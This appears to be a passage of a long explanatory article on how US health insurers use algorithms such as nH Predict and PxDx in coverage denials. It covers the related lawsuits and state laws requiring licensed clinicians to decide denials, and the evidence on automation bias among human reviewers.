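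Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said it does not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, that the handle times were averages, not limits, and that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing. It also denied tying doctors' pay to their handle times, but in 2019 Day's manager had written to her that the volume of cases a doctor completed was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna later acknowledged that managers might discuss the figures with a doctor who was far out of line with colleagues, and said it was reconsidering the spreadsheet.

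The company argued that doctors who wanted only to be fast would approve everything, because a denial requires a closer review, a letter and perhaps a phone call. Day and another former Cigna doctor said that denying was faster, since the nurse had already supplied the reasons. They could both be right. Under time pressure, a doctor who has to write a denial from scratch has a reason to approve, while one who receives a finished denial has a reason to agree with it.

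Day's files came from nurses, so her experience does not show that software caused anything. It does suggest that if software took over the drafting and the four minutes stayed the same, a medical director given a denial citing four weeks of physical therapy would have little time to find the sentence about the man's dragging foot. It is not known how often such haste led to wrong denials at Cigna. Day said she and others had asked how often appeals reversed medical directors' decisions, but no one would tell them.

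### nH Predict and the one percent target

naviHealth is a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier ones and forecasts the recovery. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company lists what the tool estimates: how much function the patient will regain, how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy is likely there, where similar patients went afterward, how much help the patient will need from a caregiver, and the risk of returning to the hospital.

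A likely discharge date is useful because someone has to arrange home care or order a walker before the patient leaves. Critics object to how they believe naviHealth used the date. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019 with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on day 17.

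The health news outlet STAT reported that managers wanted staff to follow such forecasts closely. Internal documents showed a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, according to the summary of STAT's report in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) dates that target to 2023. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours, so the goal is very unlikely to have applied to each patient separately. If it applied to an average, a coordinator who let one patient stay longer would have needed another to leave early. *Star Tribune*'s *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that patients suing the company also allege, citing STAT, that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecasts.

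UnitedHealth Group denies that the tool decides coverage. Under its procedures, care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, can approve a stay but cannot deny one. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient. Two naviHealth managers described these procedures in sworn statements, and one said that the medical directors do not rely on nH Predict.

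The same filing also shows how the forecast could affect denials without any doctor relying on it. Coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies, although they may set a different date. A patient with a forecast of 17 days may therefore face a coverage decision well before one with a forecast of 30. Denials would cluster around the predicted date even if every medical director judged independently, because that is when coverage comes up for review. The case of the patient whose coverage ended on day 17 fits this explanation as well as it fits the critics' view.

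Evidence about the target would help separate the two explanations, because coordinators have a reason to refer patients for denial on schedule if they must stay close to the forecast, but not if they use it only to plan.

### What the rise in denials can show

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained figures that insurers had not given to regulators. UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 percent in 2022, an increase from about 3,000 denials to about 34,000. The investigators point out that 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for the company.

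| Requests for admission to | Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | UnitedHealthcare | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | UnitedHealthcare | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |

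The same table gives reasons to doubt that nH Predict caused the rise. Humana had been a naviHealth client since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates also rose steeply for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, where the company says naviHealth does not use the tool. Those two kinds of facility account for about 40 percent of the additional denials between 2019 and 2022. A stricter policy across all care after a hospital stay would explain the whole pattern more easily than a tool that naviHealth used in only one setting.

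The dates are unclear too. naviHealth began some of this work for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, but in March 2021 an internal committee still described the transfer of post-hospital care to naviHealth as a future step. The denial rate for skilled nursing had already almost tripled between 2019 and 2020. Medicare had also relaxed some of its admission rules during the pandemic, which makes the years hard to compare.

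The table counts refusals to admit patients, while most complaints about nH Predict concern when patients' stays ended. The investigators did find a January 2022 presentation on naviHealth whose notes described a coordinator using the tool "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told them the document was wrong if it implied the tool made admission decisions. According to the company's court filing, coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023. If the tool had been causing the refusals, the rate should have fallen after that, unless something else replaced it. The rate was 12.9 percent in June 2024.

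That last figure comes from a letter that Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) sent to UnitedHealthcare's chief executive that July. Citing new reports from federal inspectors, the senators wrote that naviHealth denied skilled nursing admission to nursing home residents at a rate nearly 50 percent higher than other Medicare Advantage insurers did. The inspectors' findings on appeals also troubled them. They requested records since 2023 on algorithms, staffing and appeals, and asked whether UnitedHealthcare still bars software from making final denials and what it had done since October 2025 to keep predictions from unduly influencing clinicians. Their concern about naviHealth therefore does not depend on nH Predict alone, because a contractor can deny more requests through its instructions to staff or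 its reading of the criteria, with or without a forecast.

### Pressure inside the companies

Internal documents are better evidence than the timing, because they show what managers wanted from reviewers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations read more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. All three insisted that only people could issue final denials for medical reasons. The investigators accepted that this might be technically true but suspected that some insurers pressed reviewers to follow the software. They cited, among other evidence, a UnitedHealthcare test in which denials rose when reviewers used a new automated model.

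At CVS, reviewers could see the software's recommendations in the file, although the company said it did not direct reviewers to read them or base decisions on them. CVS expected the number of requests for surgery and other procedures in its Medicare Advantage division to grow by 16 percent in 2019, while the team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each reviewer would have had about 28 percent more requests.

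In January 2022 a CVS employee set a goal of sending fewer unnecessary cases to doctors. The investigators read the manager's reply as linking success to how often doctors denied the cases they received. A higher denial rate can reflect good sorting, as in the example of 1,000 requests. But doctors can also raise the rate by denying more patients, and a manager who watches only the rate can't tell which of the two happened.

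CVS also had much more money at stake in denials than in faster approvals. In October 2022 it estimated that automating up to 174,000 initial reviews of hospital and facility admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs. In the same presentation, it attributed $2.5 billion in savings on medical care to 225,000 denials of such admissions. Some of the denied care may have been unnecessary, and the reviews were meant to refuse such care. Even so, with this much money at stake, an insurer seems unlikely to judge its software only by the clerical work it saves.

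Humana is a useful comparison because the investigators could not establish how much it used predictive software to deny requests. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022. In between, a senior medical director held training sessions for reviewers, stressing the high cost of these hospitals and suggesting ways to explain denials to doctors. If the training caused the rise, an insurer can change its clinicians' decisions without an algorithm.

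### The lawsuits

The best-documented case is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients and their families filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

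The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate also comes from this suit. The patients allege that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denied patients would file 20 appeals and win 18, which is no evidence of whether the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be far lower than 90 percent. A reversal also doesn't show whether the mistake came from the tool, the coordinator or the medical director.

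In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients proceed with claims for breach of contract and a related claim of bad faith. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients argue that their premiums paid for review by people and that UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict. They could win on this argument without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

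UnitedHealth asked to limit discovery at first to the named patients and whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in their cases, but the court refused in September 2025, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, required the company to produce documents about the tool's design and goals, including documents on whether UnitedHealth meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid care coordinators, which could show whether the 1 percent target existed and what happened to people who missed it. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data, and the court left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

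UnitedHealth's latest response to the allegations, its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), dates from September 4. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them represent everyone in the same position, and says the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

Humana faces a class action on nearly identical facts because it used the same naviHealth tool, and Cigna faces a federal suit in California over PxDx. According to Potter, both companies were still defending these cases at the end of September 2026. The Cigna suit concerns batch signing of bills after care, so even a clear ruling would not settle how much a reviewer must do before refusing a prior authorization.

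### Why a required signature may not be enough

Mello and colleagues worry that the clinical review the law often requires before a denial has become a "toothless human-in-the-loop," in which a person takes part but does little to stop mistakes. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, which summarizes their research, reviewers may lack the time, expertise or incentive to question what AI recommends. Day's four minutes illustrate the lack of time, but a doctor with enough time may still lack the expertise to know what a model has left out.

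The researchers' example is a tool that predicts when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital. Such tools rarely have information about who could help the patient at home. nH Predict does estimate how much help a patient will need, but an estimate based on similar patients can't show that this patient's daughter works nights. Someone has to ask about help at home and be willing to disregard the forecast because of the answer. The insurer's oversight may not catch the omission either. The researchers note that one large insurer has adopted about 1,000 AI tools, more than they think can be supervised properly.

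Despite this criticism, Mello and colleagues support letting software approve requests that clearly qualify, and think AI could help patients appeal wrongful denials. For complex requests, they would not show the reviewer AI summaries or recommendations of denial. They trace the pressure on reviewers to cost-cutting goals that existed before AI, which fits what happened to Day. Their own assessments covered tools used by Stanford's hospitals, not by insurers, and they acknowledge that no one can tell from public data whether AI has made coverage decisions better or worse. Mello partly blames insurers for this, because they "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims" of benefit.

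Most physicians believe predictive technology will increase denials or already has, according to the senators' July letter, which cites the American Medical Association's latest survey on prior authorization, published in May 2026. These are the opinions of people who send in the requests, do much of the paperwork, and see the denials but not the insurer's internal process. They would often have no way to know whether software was involved, since fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI, according to Mello and colleagues.

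## The case for requiring a licensed clinician to decide every denial

Doctors who suspect that software lies behind a denial can rarely prove it, and patients are even less likely to find out. Many legislators are not waiting for proof and want a qualified person to be responsible for every denial, whatever software the insurer uses. In the first half of 2026, states introduced 45 bills on insurers' use of AI and enacted six of them, according to the consultancy Manatt Health's survey of new legislation, *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

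Few of these laws prohibit automation itself, and the restrictions apply to denials. Iowa's law, for example, lets an algorithm do the initial review of a request (Becker's Payer Issues, *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, 2026).

### Why supporters want a person to decide

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) opens by declaring that AI cannot comprehend human experience, including trauma, disability and fear, and that denials should come from clinicians "who are accountable for these decisions."

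The point about human experience is weaker in prior authorization than at a bedside, because a medical director never meets the patient and works from much the same file as the software. But the director can phone the treating doctor, ask what is missing from the file, and make an exception for a case the criteria don't cover, which is how the man with back pain got his scan.

Accountability is a better reason to require a clinician. A court can question a physician under oath about why she denied a scan. If a program denies it, the insurer can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the threshold the insurer chose.

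Legislators also worry about bias. In *SB 1120* (2024), its analysis of the state's bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that AI can reinforce human bias and hide it behind "the guise of mathematical neutrality." A human decision-maker helps only if she notices a pattern of bias, which is hard to do when reviewing one file at a time.

In a position paper, NAIRO (2026), the national association of companies that hear external appeals, also insists that a qualified person make the final determination. It accepts AI for sorting records, building timelines, matching guidelines and drafting a first summary of the file. Its members sell reviews by such people, so they have a commercial interest in the rule, but they also see the denials that patients contest furthest.

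### What the rules require

When a Medicare Advantage plan expects to deny a request in full or in part, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations* requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review the decision before the plan issues it. The reviewer must have a current, unrestricted license and know Medicare's coverage criteria.

CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo from the federal agency that runs Medicare, explains that plans may use an algorithm to help them decide, but must base each decision on the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. An algorithm that decides from a larger data set instead of those records does not comply.

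One of the memo's examples closely resembles the dispute over nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies. If she appeals, the plan has to prove that it was right to end coverage. The memo also forbids plans to use AI to shift their published criteria over time. That could be a problem for the kind of system NORC described, which changes its criteria to match what nurses usually approve.

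*California SB 1120* (2024) says software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. When the insurer writes to the doctor, it must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number.

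Legislators did not define "delay." An approve-or-escalate system delays every request it sends to a nurse, at least compared with those it approves in seconds. Legislators presumably did not mean to ban this kind of delay.

Illinois General Assembly's *Health care services appeals, complaints, and external independent reviews* allows only a "clinical peer" to make an adverse determination, even if the insurer uses an automated process. A peer who had no part in the first decision must hear any appeal. An older text of Illinois General Assembly's *Managed Care Reform and Patient Rights Act* defines a peer by profession and specialty, so a heart surgeon's request should not go to a dermatologist. Of the rules compared here, Illinois's are the strictest about the reviewer's expertise.

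Texas relies more on inspection. *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems* lets the state's insurance commissioner audit an insurer's use of automated decision systems at any time and requires denial notices to describe the screening criteria and identify their source.

| Rule | Who must decide a denial | What that person must consider | May software recommend denial? | What the insurer must record or disclose |
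|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Licensed physician or other appropriate professional reviews it before issue | History, doctor's recommendations, clinical notes | Not expressly barred; software may assist | Public coverage criteria; detailed reasons if a patient contests the end of post-hospital care |
| California | Licensed physician or competent licensed professional | Doctor's recommendation, history, individual circumstances | Not expressly barred | Clinical reasons, criteria, name and direct number of the professional |
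| Illinois | Clinical peer | No list in the provision on automation | Not expressly barred | Reasons and criteria in the notice of an appeal decision |
| Texas (SB 815) | Not specified in this act | No list | Unclear | Clinical basis, criteria and their source |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Licensed clinician or other competent regulated professional | The plan's terms of coverage; no list of patient records | Yes, if a professional reviews and approves the denial | System's audit logs; disclosure of where AI is used and who oversees it |

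Colorado's law specifies which patient records an AI system must base its output on, including the clinical history and the circumstances the doctor described, but not which records the clinician must review before approving a denial. The clinician must be competent, and someone must check the plan's terms of coverage, yet an insurer could argue that a clinician who read only the system's summary of the file had complied.

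A Louisiana proposal would close that gap by requiring a physician to review all the medical records and sign each denial, according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*. But at 30 seconds a page, a physician would need two and a half hours to review a 300-page record.

### Whether software may recommend a denial

A medical director who receives a finished recommendation has less to do than one who starts from the file, so it matters whether the law lets software make that recommendation. Texas legislators considered three answers to that question while drafting a single bill.

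As introduced in January 2025, Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to use of artificial intelligence in utilization review* would have barred insurers only from using AI as the "sole basis" of a denial. In March a committee replaced it with a much broader version, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), which would have barred insurers from using an automated system to suggest, recommend or assist in making a denial. It would also have allowed only a physician of the same or a similar specialty to deny a service that a physician had ordered, and required insurers to disclose their use of AI to patients.

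The enacted version omits all of that. It forbids insurers from using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination." If software recommends a denial and a physician accepts it in four minutes, one could argue that the software partly made it. An insurer would reply that legislators deleted the words "suggest" and "recommend" from the ban, presumably to allow such recommendations. The disagreement matters in practice because the final act still defines automated decision systems to include those that only suggest or recommend.

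Illinois General Assembly's *HB2472* (2023), as introduced, would have let an automated process make some initial denials and required a clinical peer only for appeals. The law in force since January 2025 requires a clinical peer for initial denials too.

Most of the 2026 laws resemble the first Texas draft. Manatt Health reports that Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota all prohibit denials based solely on AI. National Law Review notes that Georgia's law expressly permits the use of AI in decisions, so long as a qualified person acts before a denial goes out. A Minnesota bill would have gone further. The text published by the Minnesota Legislature when the bill was introduced required the physician to attest in writing that the review had not involved AI at all.

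A rule against relying "solely" on an algorithm is easy to satisfy, because almost any human involvement is enough. Utah's rule is worded differently. From January 2027, anyone who denies a request there must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* takes this to include AI. The rule also covers denials drafted by a nurse, the situation Debby Day described at Cigna. It will be difficult to enforce, because a doctor's signature doesn't show whether the doctor thought hard before agreeing with a recommendation. According to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*, Washington requires annual reports on AI-aided denials. These reports may at least help regulators decide where to investigate.

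### Patients outside the state laws

These laws do not cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. Their employers usually self-insure, which means they pay the medical bills themselves and hire a company to administer the plan. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), exempts private employers' self-insured plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects that it would also override state AI rules on claims review. The same medical director could therefore have to follow California's standard of review for one patient and a much vaguer standard for her neighbor, whose employer self-insures.

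ERISA does entitle the neighbor to a "full and fair" review, but the Labor Department has not explained what those words require when an insurer uses AI. In its clearest action so far, the department alleged that a large administrator of employers' plans had automatically denied claims in bulk without evaluating whether each patient's care was medically necessary. It said this breached ERISA's claims rules and the company's duty to act in patients' interests. The company settled and set up a fund to compensate people whose claims it had wrongly denied.

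The settlement supports the view that federal law already forbids some automated denials. It is a limited precedent because it binds only the parties and the case did not necessarily involve AI. The case also concerned an extreme practice, with no individual review. A company whose doctors spent a minute on each file would have a better defense.

Patients in these plans also have little to gain from suing. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, describes how ERISA offers very limited remedies and broadly displaces state law (preemption). Oliva's premise is that AI often generates denials in place of a human reviewer. That goes further than MACPAC's finding that most plans do not let software issue a denial, but the gap in the law exists in either case.

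Medicaid's managed care rules, written before algorithmic denials became a concern, require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny care, and do not mention automation. States can add requirements to their contracts with the plans, such as disclosing the use of AI. California's law covers its Medicaid plans only to the extent that the state obtains the necessary federal approvals.

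A state can also set conditions for insurers as their customer. *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reports that Connecticut did so in September 2026 for the insurers that cover its own workers.

The insurers' 2025 pledge on clinical denials is voluntary, though NAIRO treats it as a federal minimum underlying these rules. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that less than a year later, some insurers declined to sign an update to it.

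The state laws may not last in their present form. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The department has already joined a lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed in April 2026 against Colorado's general law on algorithmic discrimination. Within weeks, the legislature replaced that law with a much narrower one.

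That was a different statute from Colorado's insurance law. The administration also says states could still enforce general consumer protection laws, and KFF considers it unclear which rules would survive. A rule like Illinois's, under which only a clinical peer may deny care, is probably safer than a rule about what software may do, because it applies whether or not insurers use software.

### Whether naming a clinician is enough

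The main objection to these laws is that they specify who must sign and leave almost everything else to the insurer. None of the five rules in the table sets a minimum review time or requires the reviewer to form a view before seeing the software's answer. California and Medicare Advantage specify which information counts, but neither requires proof that the reviewer opened the original records. Cigna's 1.2-second signatures would be hard to defend under California's wording, but Day's four-minute reviews might well pass.

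Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, made a broader version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. They often defer to wrong advice, and when they depart from an algorithm's advice, they frequently make the decision worse.

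Green thinks such policies can do harm because they make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes onto the person who oversees it. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed human oversight. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the system.

Supporters of the clinician rule can reasonably reply that Green studied government policies, many of them about decisions such as bail and welfare, and that insurers' reviewers may behave differently. Experiments can test whether reviewers stay independent once they have seen an algorithm's answer. Supporters can also point out that patients have grounds to complain when an insurer breaks a duty to have clinicians decide. Part of the patients' lawsuit against UnitedHealth has survived because the company promised that clinicians would decide.

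The rule can help even when the reviewer adds no insight, because it makes denials more expensive. If the law required a physician to spend ten minutes on every denial, insurers would have a reason to approve small requests, as Cigna did with small claims before batch signing. This protection is crude, and it does nothing for a patient who needs a month of rehabilitation, because the insurer saves far more by denying that care than it spends on the review.

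States have also adopted parts of Green's alternative. California requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically, Texas can inspect the tools, and Colorado will require audit logs. But none of these three laws requires an insurer to show, before it starts using a tool, that its reviewers can catch the tool's mistakes. Many insurers would struggle to do so, since Mello and colleagues report that many do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias.

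Green's point about blame is the hardest to answer. California's letter to the doctor names the physician who refused the scan but not the manager who allowed that physician four minutes to decide.

### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The clinician laws mainly give reviewers the power to change the outcome, and California's also gives them some access to the relevant facts. A quota can exhaust a reviewer's self-control by late afternoon, and a bonus for speed can change her intentions, but the laws in the table regulate neither quotas nor bonuses.

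NORC recommended in 2024 that reviewers have both the authority and the ability to overturn AI decisions. A reviewer may have formal authority and still fear using it. California came close to addressing this problem for clinicians who treat patients. A state bill, AB 2575, covered protection for clinicians who override decision-support software and responsibility when they do not. It would also have stopped AI companies from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have caught the error, according to Manatt Health. The governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

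In *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose giving some of the responsibility to people outside the team that runs the software. The paper covers AI in health care generally and offers proposals, not results. An institution would decide in advance which conditions trigger a review of the system, and a named person outside that team could call for a review when they are met. The institution would treat rising complaints or repeated overrides as a warning. For example, an insurer could agree to stop using a tool for rehabilitation requests if external reviewers reversed more than a set share of those denials. That would catch a problem that no single reviewer can see, but only if enough patients appeal.

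Regulators could also set a minimum review time, and the cost would be bearable. Medicare Advantage plans denied about 4 million requests in 2024. At 20 minutes each, physicians would need about 1.36 million hours, or roughly 760 people working 1,800 hours a year. At four minutes each, 150 would be enough. The 600 or so extra physicians, at $400,000 each, would cost $240 million a year across the whole program, or about $60 per denial. This estimate is rough because some denials are administrative and physicians also read requests that they go on to approve. A doctor could meet the minimum by leaving a file open without reading it. A log of which documents the doctor opened would be harder to fake.

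### Review without an AI summary

If AI summaries and recommended denials were withheld, as Mello and colleagues propose, clinicians reviewing complex requests would have to find the facts themselves. Their decisions would then be more their own than if they had signed a draft.

The cost depends on how much time a summary saves, which insurers have not published. In the earlier example, software cleared 700 of 1,000 requests and left clinicians with 300 hard files at 20 minutes each. Suppose a summary would cut that to 12 minutes. Doing without it adds 8 minutes to each file:

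300 × 8 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours per 1,000 requests.

The insurer would still be better off than before it had any software. In this example, automatic approvals alone save 3,500 minutes, and adding summaries raises the total to 5,900 minutes, about 59 percent of the possible savings.

The insurer could keep more of the time saved by withholding summaries only from the physicians. Nurses don't issue denials, so a nurse misled by a summary cannot deny care on her own. If nurses passed on 100 of the 300 files, physicians would spend about 13 extra hours reading instead of 40. However, a nurse who has read the summary may repeat its omissions in her notes. To be sure that physicians read the file fresh, the insurer would also have to hide the notes, which amounts to a blind second review.

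Reviewing records without software also carries a medical risk, because a tired physician with 300 pages to read may miss a sentence that software would have found. In the back pain case, the nurse and the medical director both overlooked the dragging foot, and neither was using software. A search tool that takes the reviewer to every mention of weakness or numbness, without drawing a conclusion, might keep the reviewer from missing evidence or being swayed by the software's judgment. Alternatively, the physician could record a provisional decision before seeing the summary, then be required to explain any change. That would take longer than either method alone, but it would leave a record of what the physician thought before seeing the summary.

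NAIRO, by contrast, would let AI prepare a first synthesis even for external review. It also wants an audit trail for each case and reviewers trained to question the synthesis. But if the insurer's software and the external reviewer's both leave out the therapist's sentence, the man with back pain could lose his appeal for the same reason the insurer denied his original request.

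## Whether reviewers still judge independently after seeing the algorithm's answer

Having a licensed clinician decide every denial protects patients only if she is willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes disagreement less likely. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. Most of the experiments test physicians on diagnostic problems, and the closest evidence from inside an insurer is a few lines in the minutes of a UnitedHealthcare committee.

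### How software can change a reviewer's decision

Suppose the medical director opens the back pain file and sees "criteria not met, four of six weeks of therapy completed" at the top. She turns to the therapy notes, counts four weeks and agrees. She has checked the software's answer correctly, but without asking whether the patient has nerve damage. People's later judgments tend to shift toward the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Here, the software's answer also determined what she looked for.

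Software that only escalates requests can have a similar but milder effect. After triage, a larger share of the files that reach a reviewer deserve denial. A reviewer who knows this has good reason to be more suspicious of escalated files in general, but she may also be suspicious of a file that the software escalated only because it missed a sentence.

A reviewer can also miss evidence without deferring to the algorithm. If software picks out the relevant pages but leaves out the therapist's note, a reviewer who relies only on her own reading of those pages will miss what the note says about the foot unless she takes the time to search the rest of the record. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. Denials are often hard to verify because they tend to rest on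 something missing from the chart. A reviewer can check a reported X-ray from March by opening that page, but she can confirm that there is no sign of nerve damage only by reading the whole record, which a medical director with four minutes won't do.

Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. At Cigna, Debby Day could accept a nurse's draft denial with a few clicks but had to build her own case to approve the request. A naviHealth coordinator working under the reported 1 percent target would have had to explain a longer stay but not one that matched the forecast. How much this matters in practice is hard to tell because insurers have not disclosed how long people spend on the files they deny, according to Stanford researchers in Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*.

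People can also err by trusting an algorithm too little. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion," in which people override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate than they are. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians, so a medical director may not follow the software.

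### UnitedHealthcare's two tools

UnitedHealthcare set up a committee in early 2021 to oversee its utilization review. Within a few months, the committee had considered two new tools, according to minutes obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The tools are easy to confuse, but only one came with a reported rise in denials.

Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization directs a nurse or doctor to the parts of the record that bear on a request. The minutes describe it as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial." In testing, it cut review time by six to ten minutes. When committee members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the clinician had to verify that the primary evidence was acceptable. This checks the evidence the tool found but does little to catch evidence it missed. The committee approved the tool in April 2021. The investigators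 report no effect on denials.

The other tool, the auto authorization model, sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those it would hold for staff. It weighed how often the company already denied the service, the potential for fraud or waste, and how much money automatic approval would save over staff review. According to the April minutes, early testing had brought "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate." The company had "validated" the increase and attributed it to contrary evidence that the original review had missed. The investigators add in a footnote that the model did not take denials away from clinicians, but clinicians who used it denied more requests.

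In May, committee members worried about the cost of rising manual review in the Medicare Advantage division. They tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether, under some of its rules, requests should go to a person instead of being decided automatically.

The company's explanation is plausible. Reviewers sometimes miss things. If the original reviewers approved surgery for patients whose charts contained a good reason against it, the extra denials corrected those mistakes and may have spared some patients a harmful procedure.

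The same words would also fit if reviewers were being pushed toward denial. A reviewer who knows that a model has held a file back may look for a reason to deny the request, and a chart of several hundred pages usually contains something that could serve as one. The minutes, as the investigators quote them, don't identify who validated the new denials or whether those people knew what the model had done. They mention only missed evidence against the request. A tool that simply helped people read better should also have uncovered missed evidence in patients' favor, like the sentence about the dragging foot, and changed some denials to approvals.

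The way the company calculated the denial rate could also explain the increase. If it counted only files that staff reviewed, the rate would rise as soon as the model began handling the easy approvals, just as it rose from 8 to 27 percent in the invented caseload. That would not account for the missed evidence, so it is unlikely to be the only cause.

A blind second review, by clinicians who have seen neither the model's output nor the first decision, could show whether the model helps reviewers catch requests that should be denied or pushes them toward denial. Suppose the original reviewers denied 80 of 1,000 test files, and reviewers using the model denied the same 80 plus 20 that had been approved. The company could mix those 20 with other files and give them to physicians who knew nothing of the test. If the physicians denied 18 of the 20, the original reviewers had probably missed reasons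 for denial, but if they denied only five, the model had probably pushed its users toward denial. Counting how many decisions changed from denial to approval would also help. Appeals would be a poor substitute for the second review because patients and doctors contest so few denials.

The investigators did not publish the size of the increase, the number of files or the kinds of care involved. The minutes are good evidence that a model can change what clinicians decide while they remain formally in charge, but don't show that the new decisions were worse.

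### Experiments with wrong advice

In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong because they chose it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran one in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they wished. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

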